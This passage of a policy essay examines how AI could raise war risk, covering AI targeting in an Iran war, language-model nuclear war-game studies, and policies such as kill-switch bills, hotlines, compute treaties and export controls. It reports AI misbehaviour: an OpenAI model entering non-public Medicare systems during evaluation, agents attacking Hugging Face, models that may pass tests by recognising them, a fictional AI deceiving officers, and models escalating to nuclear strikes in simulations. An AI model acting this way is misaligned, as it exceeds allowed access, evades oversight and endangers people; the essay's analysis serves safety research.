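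Governments made dangerous mistakes long before they had AI, so these cases don't show that AI makes war more likely. To do so, AI would have to make such mistakes more common, harder to notice, or quicker to act on.

### More false alarms

AI could make false alarms more common by making it easier to look for threats. Suppose that one cargo in 10,000 contains parts for a nuclear weapon, and that a chatbot gives the wrong answer about 1 percent of cargoes. If analysts use it to check 10,000 cargoes, it will probably flag the dangerous one, but it will also flag about 100 harmless ones. Only about 1 percent of its alarms will be real, even though it is right 99 percent of the time. When checking a manifest took a person all day, analysts checked only ships they already had reason to suspect, so a larger share of their alarms were real.

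The same arithmetic supported Petrov's judgment that the alarm was false. Nuclear attacks are so rare that almost any warning of one, from almost any system, is probably an error.

The number of people who could pass on such errors is growing quickly. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reported that 1.5 million Pentagon workers were using GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, in June. The Jerusalem Post, citing several officials, adds that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. Most of this work is harmless paperwork, but people who get used to trusting an AI tool to summarize a budget may also trust the same kind of tool about a ship's cargo, and it can make mistakes in both.

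Enemies can also plant falsehoods. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned that hostile groups with simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026). A leader might believe a forged video of an attack, or dismiss a real warning because it could be a forgery.

### Trusting the machine too much

People who work with automated systems tend to accept the system's output and stop looking for evidence against it. Psychologists call this automation bias. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had very little time, believed the classification and fired, killing both men in the jet.

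Trusting a machine less is not always safer. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them as if to attack, but the ship's computer had correctly recorded that it was climbing. General advice to be sceptical is not enough, because people need to know when a system is likely to be wrong.

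Language models make this harder because they can argue for their answers in confident prose, with details from several sources, whereas a Patriot battery only displays a classification. The reader may take the sources as independent confirmation when the model has only combined them into a mistaken account. This may have misled the analyst. It can't explain the behaviour of the officers who planned the boarding, however, if they didn't know that AI was involved, because they were trusting a colleague's report, as officers have always had to do.

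### Speed and the school in Minab

AI can also speed up war beyond people's ability to supervise it. In the war with Iran, American special operations troops used AI to turn top-secret intelligence into a less secret version within seconds so that they could share it with drone operators, according to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how the American command in the Middle East used Anthropic's Claude through Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir. Every American combatant command now has Maven, as a speaker in a Carnegie Endowment discussion noted.

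The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. If one person needed half an hour to check each target properly, checking them all would take 500 hours, or a full working day for more than 60 people. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the programme that Maven grew out of, said that by 2017 he could barely find people to work in targeting.

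An American missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab in late February and killed an estimated 120 children. The OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, attributes more than 160 civilian deaths in Iran, apparently from this strike, to an AI system's error in recognising a target.

The investigation found a different cause. The building had once been an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Other people reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, and the military relied on seven-year-old pictures. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry.

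It is unclear whether Claude suggested the school as a target. Even if it did, the known errors were human, and a human planner working from the same database would have seen the same wrong label. AI may still have contributed by producing so many targets that nobody had time to question this one. The military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it here. We can't tell how much speed mattered without knowing whether commanders skipped the check because they were in a hurry.

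In 1999 a similar error killed three Chinese citizens when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The American government blamed outdated maps and databases, but many people in China did not believe this. There were violent protests but no war. That crisis involved one building, and leaders had days to deal with it. If AI helped the United States strike thousands of targets in the first days of a war over Taiwan, several such mistakes could happen at once, and China might have to decide within hours whether they were deliberate.

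### Finding and disabling nuclear weapons

Even if Fearon is right that AI could not wipe out an enemy's nuclear weapons in time, leaders who feared such a strike would be less willing to wait when a warning arrived, which would make false alarms more dangerous.

Suppose a government receives a warning of an attack that might be false. If the warning is false and the government launches its missiles, it starts a nuclear war, which we count as a loss of 100. If the attack is real and the government waits, it loses some of its ability to hit back, a loss we call *L*. Launching is better than waiting only if the probability that the attack is real exceeds 100 ÷ (100 + *L*).

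| Loss from waiting if the attack is real | How sure the government must be before launching |
|---|---|
| 1 (its weapons are well hidden) | 99 percent |
| 25 | 80 percent |
| 100 (it would lose nearly everything) | 50 percent |

Real leaders don't calculate like this, and even 50 percent is a lot of confidence to place in a single warning. But the calculation is right that if AI makes a country's missiles easier to find, its leaders have more reason to launch on weaker evidence, or to let lower-ranking officers launch without asking them. Either change would give someone like Petrov less chance to recognize a false alarm before a launch.

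There is some evidence that AI helps find military forces, though not nuclear ones. MizarVision, a Chinese company, claims that it located American weapons in the Middle East before the war with Iran and worked out how American carrier groups refuel, but it doesn't disclose where its data comes from (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Aircraft carriers are huge and sail on the surface, so finding one is little evidence that AI can find a submarine. The company's claim that it can track shipments of American medium-range missiles in real time is more relevant, because several countries keep nuclear missiles on trucks. Even so, tracking a shipment in peacetime is much easier than tracking launchers whose crews are trying to hide.

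AI might also help hackers break into the systems that control nuclear weapons or warn of an attack. A country that discovered such an intrusion would have trouble telling whether the intruder wanted to spy on the system or disable it. In a crisis, its leaders might assume the intruder wanted to disable it.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what language models would do in a crisis by having them play national leaders. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran war games among invented countries. Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025) lists the models in these early experiments as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, an unrefined version of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Most of them escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and a few games ended in nuclear strikes. All these models are now badly out of date.

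Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a similar experiment with three newer models. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led rival nuclear powers. Every turn, each player publicly announced what it intended to do and privately chose its actual move from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

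| How far the model went | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or posturing | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield, or beyond | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threats of an all-out nuclear attack, or beyond | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row is based on three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but Payne's game included random accidents that sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Two of these accidents turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

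GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games with no fixed time limit, and in every game with a known final turn. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, not even a minimal concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position.

A much larger experiment got calmer results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. They varied the details and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. The share of answers that recommended either using or threatening to use them ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

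GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so the choice of models doesn't explain the whole gap. Part of it comes from how the researchers counted. Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 percent of 16-turn games, which is still far below 64 percent. The rest of the gap is probably because Payne's models faced a rival that was also escalating, and many of the models were about to lose.

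The models in the benchmark also often contradicted themselves. A model's five answers all agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and for 24 percent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

These results are weak evidence of how a government with an AI adviser would behave. A model that plays a leader makes the decision itself, whereas an adviser has to persuade people who may have families in the target area and who have spent their careers learning why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. The model may also treat the exercise as a game to win, and Payne's experiment was one. Jensen and colleagues point out that a government would also give its adviser instructions, documents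 and tools that could change the model's behaviour.

It would help to know how human players would have acted. In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Payne says the models were significantly more aggressive, but the original wording, quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, is that their responses "can be more aggressive". Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. A better test would be to give similar groups of officials the same crisis, some with an AI adviser and some without, and compare their decisions.

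The experiments suggest one way an AI adviser could be dangerous even if officials are free to ignore it. An official who already wants to threaten a nuclear attack could ask the same question several times and show colleagues the answer that agrees with him. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons, but those humans can still misuse advice in this way.

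### Could AI prevent wars?

AI might also make some wars less likely. If states sometimes fight because they misjudge each other's strength, better information should help them reach a settlement. By reading far more than any team of analysts, an AI system could detect that an enemy is preparing to defend itself rather than attack, or that it is bluffing.

Rhombus Power, an American contractor, claims it used AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance with 80 percent certainty (Fortune, 2024). One correct prediction means little unless we also know which of its predictions failed. The American government also saw the invasion coming and warned about it publicly, but Russia invaded anyway. A good warning can help a country prepare, but it can't prevent a war the other side has decided to start.

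AI may be more useful for understanding opponents. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Tech Brew (2024) that AI could help diplomats find their blind spots and work out what an adversary might do. She was building a game in which a model would imitate a particular foreign government. However, Jensen and colleagues found that models chose nuclear options in an average of 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, but only about 10 percent when advising the United States in the same situations. North Korea may be more willing to make nuclear threats, or the models may have learned a stereotype. American officials who practised against an exaggerated North Korea could become too quick to expect an attack.

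A machine might also stay calm when people don't, because it doesn't get tired or worry about looking weak in front of colleagues. In the benchmark, Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 percent of its answers, more than any other model. But it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of answers, so a government could not count on it to be calm every time. GPT-5.2's change of behaviour under a deadline is a bigger worry, because leaders would want calm advice most when time was running out.

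Armed forces also have their own reasons to be careful. Helen Toner, interim head of a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, told the Associated Press that the public tends to underestimate the military's caution with new technology. She said commanders want to avoid "simply identifying targets incorrectly", as KSL NewsRadio's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* reported. Officials did eventually check the report about the ship, and an automatic cross-check against ordinary online maps might have saved the school in Minab.

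Faster analysis could give people more time to think. If a missile takes half an hour to arrive and staff need ten minutes to assess the warning, a system that assesses it in one minute gives leaders nine more minutes to decide. In 1983 such a system could have compared the satellite signals with radar, cloud cover and the position of the sun, and Petrov might have learned straight away that the signals were reflected sunlight. But nobody could have tested the system on a real nuclear attack, and he would still have had to decide whether to trust the result.

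## Which policies each danger calls for, and where they clash

Most AI policies mainly address one of the two dangers, and some reduce one while increasing the other. A faster check of the satellite signals might have helped Petrov, but it would not stop the hypothetical drug-research system from releasing its virus. The table compares each measure with leaving things as they are.

| Measure | Autonomous threat | Human conflict |
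|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Lower | Unclear: fewer malfunctions, but more dependable weapons |
| Outside testing before release | Somewhat lower | Little effect |
| Shutdown requirements | Lower, if someone acts in time | Little effect |
| Limits on development in one country | Lower there, but not elsewhere | Unclear |
| Human control over nuclear launch | Little effect | Lower |
| Checks on AI-made intelligence | Slightly lower | Lower |
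| Arms control for particular weapons | Slightly lower | Lower, if each side can check on the other |
| Hotlines | Slightly lower | Lower |
| Verified limits on the largest training runs | Lower | Lower |
| Export controls on chips | Lower, if the leader spends the extra time on safety | Unclear |
| Racing to be first | Higher | Higher, unless rivals give up |

### Measures against misaligned AI

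Alignment researchers try to prevent AI systems from developing unintended aims. If they succeeded completely, the autonomous threat would disappear. Their results so far are patchy, so governments also need measures for systems whose training has gone wrong.

Outside testing is one of these. A company that has spent billions on a model has a reason to interpret a worrying result generously, and an outside tester has less of one. But a model that can tell when it is being tested may pass anyway, and a test just before release can come too late. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) mentions that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. The attack on Hugging Face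 also happened during internal testing, so outside testers would need access before a company lets a new model operate freely on the company's computers, not only before customers get it.

Shutdown requirements address failures that tests miss. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Lieu, 2026). *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could also order a company to shut down a model that put human life or the economy at risk. The department could step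 in during a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend.

That definition fits the Hugging Face attack. It doesn't fit the invented missile war, or any other war in which every AI obeys.

A shutdown power is also useless if nobody uses it. OpenAI let its tests resume after the first warning signs, and the committee in *AI 2027* kept Agent-4 running for fear of China. An official at Homeland Security would face the same pressure if ordering a shutdown meant turning off America's best system while China's kept running. An American order also might not stop copies of a model on servers abroad.

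Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass the bill before the newly elected members took their seats. President Trump may be an obstacle. On 19 November he said he opposed "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general, from today's chatbots to systems far better than humans.

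A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would limit AI development. Such limits could work even if alignment research failed, because they could keep AI systems too weak to overpower people, whatever the systems' aims. But an American law doesn't bind Chinese companies. If the United States stopped alone, China would have less to fear from it, but the United States would expect to be weaker later. In the worked example of a preventive war, the side that expects to be weaker later attacks. One-sided limits could therefore make war either more or less likely.

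### Measures against war

At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If both countries stick to this, no automatic system can start a nuclear war between them by retaliating against an attack that never happened. But people made every decision in the invented missile war, so this agreement would not have changed those decisions. A president who has five minutes to decide and only a machine's warning to go on has fairly limited control.

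Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described the agreement in two ways in a television interview. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. Under the second, narrower version, a president who personally orders a war has kept the agreement, even if AI then picks a thousand targets a day and nobody checks them.

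Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Even with an explanation, it would be hard to enforce, because an armed drone looks the same from outside whether or not a person approves each strike, and a software update can quickly change whether that approval is required.

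Checks on AI-made intelligence need no treaty, so a government could start them immediately. It could require every report to state which parts came from a model, and require a second analyst to read the original documents before anyone acts. In the earlier cargo example, only about 1 percent of the chatbot's alarms were real. If a second check cleared 90 of the 100 harmless cargoes and still flagged the dangerous one, that share would rise to 9 percent. The second analyst would have to work without the chatbot, because it might repeat its mistake.

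Such checks would also help a little against misaligned AI. Agent-5 would have found it harder to fool American officers who insisted on seeing the evidence, although a superintelligence could probably forge some of it.

Arms control could restrict particular weapons, such as drones that choose their own targets. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, explains why such treaties are rare even though weapons are expensive. They draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that the main obstacle is inspection. Each government has to reveal enough to prove it is complying, but not so much that its enemy learns how to defeat it. To confirm that a Chinese drone can't fire without permission, for example, American inspectors might have to read its software, and they could then look for ways to jam it.

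The trade-off is worst when a technology's military and civilian versions look alike and both are in wide use. AI in general fits that description, so Katzke and Futerman think a treaty covering all of it would fail. They suggest separate agreements for autonomous drones, automated hacking and AI that can design biological weapons.

### The AI hotline and the Trump–Xi meetings

Trump hosted Xi in Washington in late September 2026. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported.

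The American and Chinese governments used different names for the subject of their talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had chosen the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". The American statement announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but the Chinese one announced an "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which otherwise match closely.

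The channel's value depends on details that neither government had published by mid-November. EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff it, which incidents a government had to report, or what should happen after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that unless countries agree on such details, one could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

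Suppose agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers. American officials could quickly call to explain that it was an accident, but they would say the same if they had planned the attack. They would be more convincing if they also sent the model's logs, a list of the affected machines and some proof that the agents had stopped. This information would also help Chinese engineers find any copies still running, so the channel between the two governments could be of some use against misaligned AI.

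Bessent expressed larger hopes before the Shenzhen meeting. He expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the talks had not mentioned sharing these methods. It also quotes the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan, who thought cooperation might begin with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

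In Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance. By the end of November, the two governments had a channel without published rules, a principle about military AI without a procedure, and undefined guardrails, none of which limits what either country may build. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), a discussion among experts after the September meeting, describes Taiwan and the competition over technology as unresolved.

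These agreements are still worth having. A channel costs almost nothing, and officials who have already dealt with each other over a minor accident will find it easier to talk during a serious one.

### Verified limits on the largest training runs

Training a leading model takes a vast number of chips running for months in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Two governments could therefore agree to cap the computing used in any single training run and monitor each other's data centres. If the cap held, nobody would build a superintelligence, so there would be neither a misaligned one that could escape nor an obedient one that a rival could fear.

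The checking would have several layers. Each country would declare its large data centres, and satellites would look for undeclared ones. Katzke and Futerman add outside auditors, whistleblowers and mechanisms built into chips to record or restrict how people use the chips. Anyone who cheated would have to evade all of these checks, not just one.

Large training runs are hard to hide because they take so long on a small number of chips. Suppose the limit is 10 million chip-days, which 100,000 chips would use up in 100 days. A government with 10,000 hidden chips would need 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to reach it. During that time, a spy or an unhappy engineer could give the project away.

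Better training methods would weaken this protection. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year, after three years the 10,000 hidden chips could match the original run in 125 days. The legal limit would therefore have to fall every year. A cheat could also divide the work among many small sites. Katzke and Futerman accept that either development would make control harder.

Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. That argument is weaker now that companies build enormous data centres to serve ordinary customers. Chips used to run a chatbot today can be used to train a new model next month, and satellite images can't show the difference. Inspectors would have to go inside, where they might learn commercial or military secrets. To reduce this problem,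 though not remove it, they suggest keeping the largest training sites separate from the computers that run military AI.

The United States already struggles to track the chips its own companies design. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, broke American rules by diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rents chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. A treaty would require reliable records of who uses every large data centre in the world, including those in China, which American officials can't currently visit.

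Verification doesn't have to be perfect, though. Katzke and Futerman assign the following payoffs to racing and holding back, where a higher number is better for the state choosing.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

The best choice is to match what the rival does, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, racing would be best regardless of what the rival did, and a treaty would be much harder to sustain.

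A state that is unsure whether its rival is holding back should hold back if *q* > *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*), where *q* is the chance that the rival is holding back, *a* is what the state gains by holding back when the rival does too, and *b* is what it loses by holding back when the rival races. In the table, *a* is 8 and *b* is 1, so the state should hold back if *q* is greater than one in nine.

But the numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the 0 for trusting a rival that cheats. A state that held back while its rival built a superintelligence might lose its independence. If we replace the 0 with −20, the state must be at least 72 percent sure of its rival before it holds back. If inspectors have an 80 percent chance of catching a secret project early enough for the state to start racing too, trusting a cheat is worth −3.2 on average instead of −20, and the required confidence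 falls to 34 percent. Imperfect inspections could therefore make a treaty possible between governments that don't much trust each other.

Governments also have to decide how to respond to a country that cheats. In a 2023 article for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a strike could stop a misaligned superintelligence, but it is also how the invented missile war began. Katzke and Futerman think such threats may be unnecessary, because a state that understands the dangers has no reason to race as long as it trusts the others to hold back. This is too optimistic if even one government believes it can control a superintelligence and get away with building it. A treaty that specified milder responses, such as an inspection and then a cut in chip supplies, would give both sides something to try before firing missiles.

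### Export controls

The United States also limits Chinese AI unilaterally, by banning sales of its most advanced chips to China. The best AI chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, which Reuters describes as second-tier. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting chips abroad. Tang reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify the end users. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also require licences, because the department sees a high risk that chips sold there will be diverted.

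Controls could reduce the danger from misaligned AI by giving the leader more time. In May 2026 Anthropic argued for an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The committee in *AI 2027* had a lead of two months, so any long delay for safety would have let China catch up. With a lead of 12 months, it could have gone back to the weaker system for half a year and still been ahead.

That works only if the leader spends the extra time on safety. A company that is a year ahead of China may be only a month ahead of an American competitor, and chip controls don't slow that competitor. The leader might also use the time to extend its lead.

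But a longer lead is more frightening for China. A government two months ahead may lose its advantage before it can use it, while a government two years ahead has time to build weapons with its AI and plan an attack. A lead long enough to be useful for safety is therefore long enough to alarm a rival, and the country ahead can't easily promise to use it only for safety. How much this matters depends on whether Chinese leaders believe AI could give anyone a decisive advantage. If they expect only gradual gains, chip controls are an economic grievance and a poor reason for war.

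The Shenzhen meeting went ahead in November and the leaders talked about guardrails, which is weak evidence that controls and diplomacy can coexist. But neither side gave up much in what they agreed to. A treaty limiting training would require China to give up far more, and Chinese leaders might reasonably ask why they should accept it from a country that is already trying to hold them back.

Controls may also become less effective over time by pushing China to make advanced chips domestically. Bessent told his interviewer that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind". He was defending his government's policy, so he had reason to play down China's progress. If China succeeds, the United States will no longer be able to slow it by refusing sales. It will also be unable to use sales records to estimate how many chips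 China has, which would make a later treaty harder to verify. But the new requirement to identify end users could produce some of the records a treaty would need.

### Racing to be first

Those who want the United States to race argue that China will build a superintelligence anyway, so a democracy should build one first. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project.

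Katzke and Futerman describe a situation in which racing would be rational. American leaders are about to build a superintelligence and think they have a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. They think that if they stop, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which they consider just as bad as losing control. Racing looks better to them because it carries the lower risk.

But the conclusion is fragile. It reverses if a treaty can bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, or if the chance of losing control is above 20 percent. It also reverses if racing carries more than about an 11 percent chance of an equally disastrous war, because the two risks of racing would together exceed 20 percent.

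Katzke and Futerman think racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating for three reasons, all based on the racers' own assumption that it would bring a decisive advantage.

1. **It could start a war.** If China believes that an American superintelligence could disarm it, it has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. The United States could avoid this if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then China wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to beat it. Secrecy could also help, but a project of that size is very hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but this requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Guarding the project better doesn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the model, the lead disappears, and if they can't, an attack becomes more tempting.

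2. **The winner could lose control.** An AI able to defeat every army could also defeat its owner's. And it would bring a decisive advantage only if it improved very quickly, since otherwise rivals would catch up or attack in time. Very quick improvement is also what makes an AI hardest to control. Methods that work on one version may fail on a much stronger one a few weeks later, and a race takes money and people away from finding new ones.

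3. **The winner could lose its democracy.** Whoever controlled the system, perhaps one company or a few officials, would be as far ahead of the rest of the country as the country was ahead of its enemies. They could ignore the courts and Congress, or stage a coup. A project carried out quickly and in secret would give voters no chance to set limits beforehand.

A government with an 80 percent chance of clearing each of these three hurdles would have only a 51 percent chance of clearing all three in a row.

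Perfect alignment would remove the second hurdle but not the others. The other side might still attack, and the AI would obey whoever gave it orders, including someone planning a coup. Racing looks much better if AI does what its owner wants, but obedience alone doesn't make racing safe.

Supporters of racing can still dispute the payoffs in the table above, where racing alone is worth 2 and joint restraint is worth 10. A government that expected to keep control, avoid war and write the rules for the next century might value winning at 12. Racing would then be its best choice whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how good winning would be.

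The argument also won't persuade someone who rejects its starting assumption, that AI could give a country a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman say they don't defend this assumption and only show what follows from it. If Fearon is right that AI can't overcome nuclear deterrence, there is much less reason to attack an AI project or to race for one. A country might still want better AI than its competitors for ordinary economic and military reasons. Bessent, for instance, argued that American companies need to stay ahead because that is the best defence against Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks. *The Manhattan Trap* allows for a policy of seeking a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

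### Aligned AI as a better weapon

Generals don't want a weapon that might ignore orders, so armies will limit what they do with AI while it is unreliable. Alignment research removes that limit by making AI reliable.

The scientist Michael Nielsen makes a broader form of this argument in a talk about why experts disagree over superintelligence. He thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligent systems would give people, whether or not the systems escape control. Understanding nature deeply enough to cure diseases also means understanding how to cause them. Quantum mechanics helped produce both modern molecular biology and nuclear weapons, and nobody could have had the knowledge behind the first without the knowledge behind the second.

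Nielsen worries that nature may contain a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one yet, but he gives some candidates. Researchers once accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed every vaccinated mouse, and an engineered human virus might combine the worst features of several diseases. Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, thought there was a way to build a bomb so simple that he refused to describe it. A superintelligence might find such recipes in years instead of centuries.

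Companies can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen thinks this protection won't last. Armies and some independent developers will want models without these limits, which can be cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a freely available model much more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic virus. Nielsen concludes that much well-intentioned alignment work brings dangerous abilities closer without making the world better able to survive them.

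The reply Nielsen takes most seriously is that society will adapt. Governments can control the equipment for making viruses, companies can screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and AI can help with both. He expects this to work in the short term but doubts it will keep working as the technology becomes more powerful. One of his own examples is more hopeful than he makes it sound, because it shows that people sometimes act before a disaster. Many of the scientists working towards mirror bacteria, which immune systems might fail to recognise, publicly gave up the work once they understood the danger, before anyone had made such an organism.

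His conclusion about alignment also depends on what would happen without alignment research. If companies would build superintelligence nearly as fast without it, abandoning the research would leave the dangerous knowledge in place and add a system that nobody controls. His argument is stronger if better alignment is what makes AI useful enough to attract investment and military buyers. Both effects are probably real. As a hypothetical example, suppose alignment research reduced the risk from misaligned AI from 10 to 5 percent. It would be worthwhile if it raised the risk from war and misuse from 4 to 6 percent, but not if it raised that risk to 12 percent.

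Unreliable weapons are dangerous too. A more dependable missile-warning system, for example, would raise fewer false alarms. Nielsen's argument applies more strongly to AI that makes an attack easier than to AI that helps people understand what is happening.

Alignment also doesn't have to mean obedience. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' orders, for the same reason we want soldiers to refuse illegal ones. Such a system would be less useful for a coup or an unprovoked attack. But it would sometimes pursue aims its operators did not intend, and if it was wrong about which orders were illegal, they might be unable to correct it. A government at war might also buy a more compliant model instead. Whether alignment makes war more likely therefore depends partly on what developers align their systems to,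 and on whether armies will accept systems that can refuse orders.

### The same fear, opposite policies

Many people who worry more about governments than about rogue AI want a calmer relationship with China, but others want to race it. Neither group needs to believe that AI will ever have aims of its own. Ferguson, who expects a crisis over Taiwan, calls for détente, a deliberate easing of tension like that between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects states with superintelligence to completely dominate those without it, and concludes that the United States and its allies must develop it first.

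The two camps disagree about how China would react to an American lead. Supporters of racing expect China to give up, or at least to be too weak to do much damage. Supporters of détente expect sabotage or a preventive attack, as in the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The camps also disagree about whether either government would keep a promise to hold back once it thought it could win.

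The American government's policy contains both views. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recalls that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November Bessent praised the agreement on military AI and, in the same interview, said American companies had to keep their lead. He saw no contradiction, and there may be none for modest agreements, since a country can keep humans in charge of its weapons and still have better AI than its rivals. Keeping a treaty that forbids superintelligence, however, would mean giving up the race to build one.

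The incident channel could offer some evidence of which camp is right. If either government uses it to report an embarrassing accident before the other notices, larger agreements will look more realistic. If each admits only what the other already knows, it will be harder to argue that either would be honest about a secret training run.

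## How to divide attention between the two dangers

A government can set up an incident channel and pay for alignment research in the same week, but it has limited money and few capable officials. In September 2026 a public argument began over whether people were worrying about the wrong danger.

### The argument of September 2026

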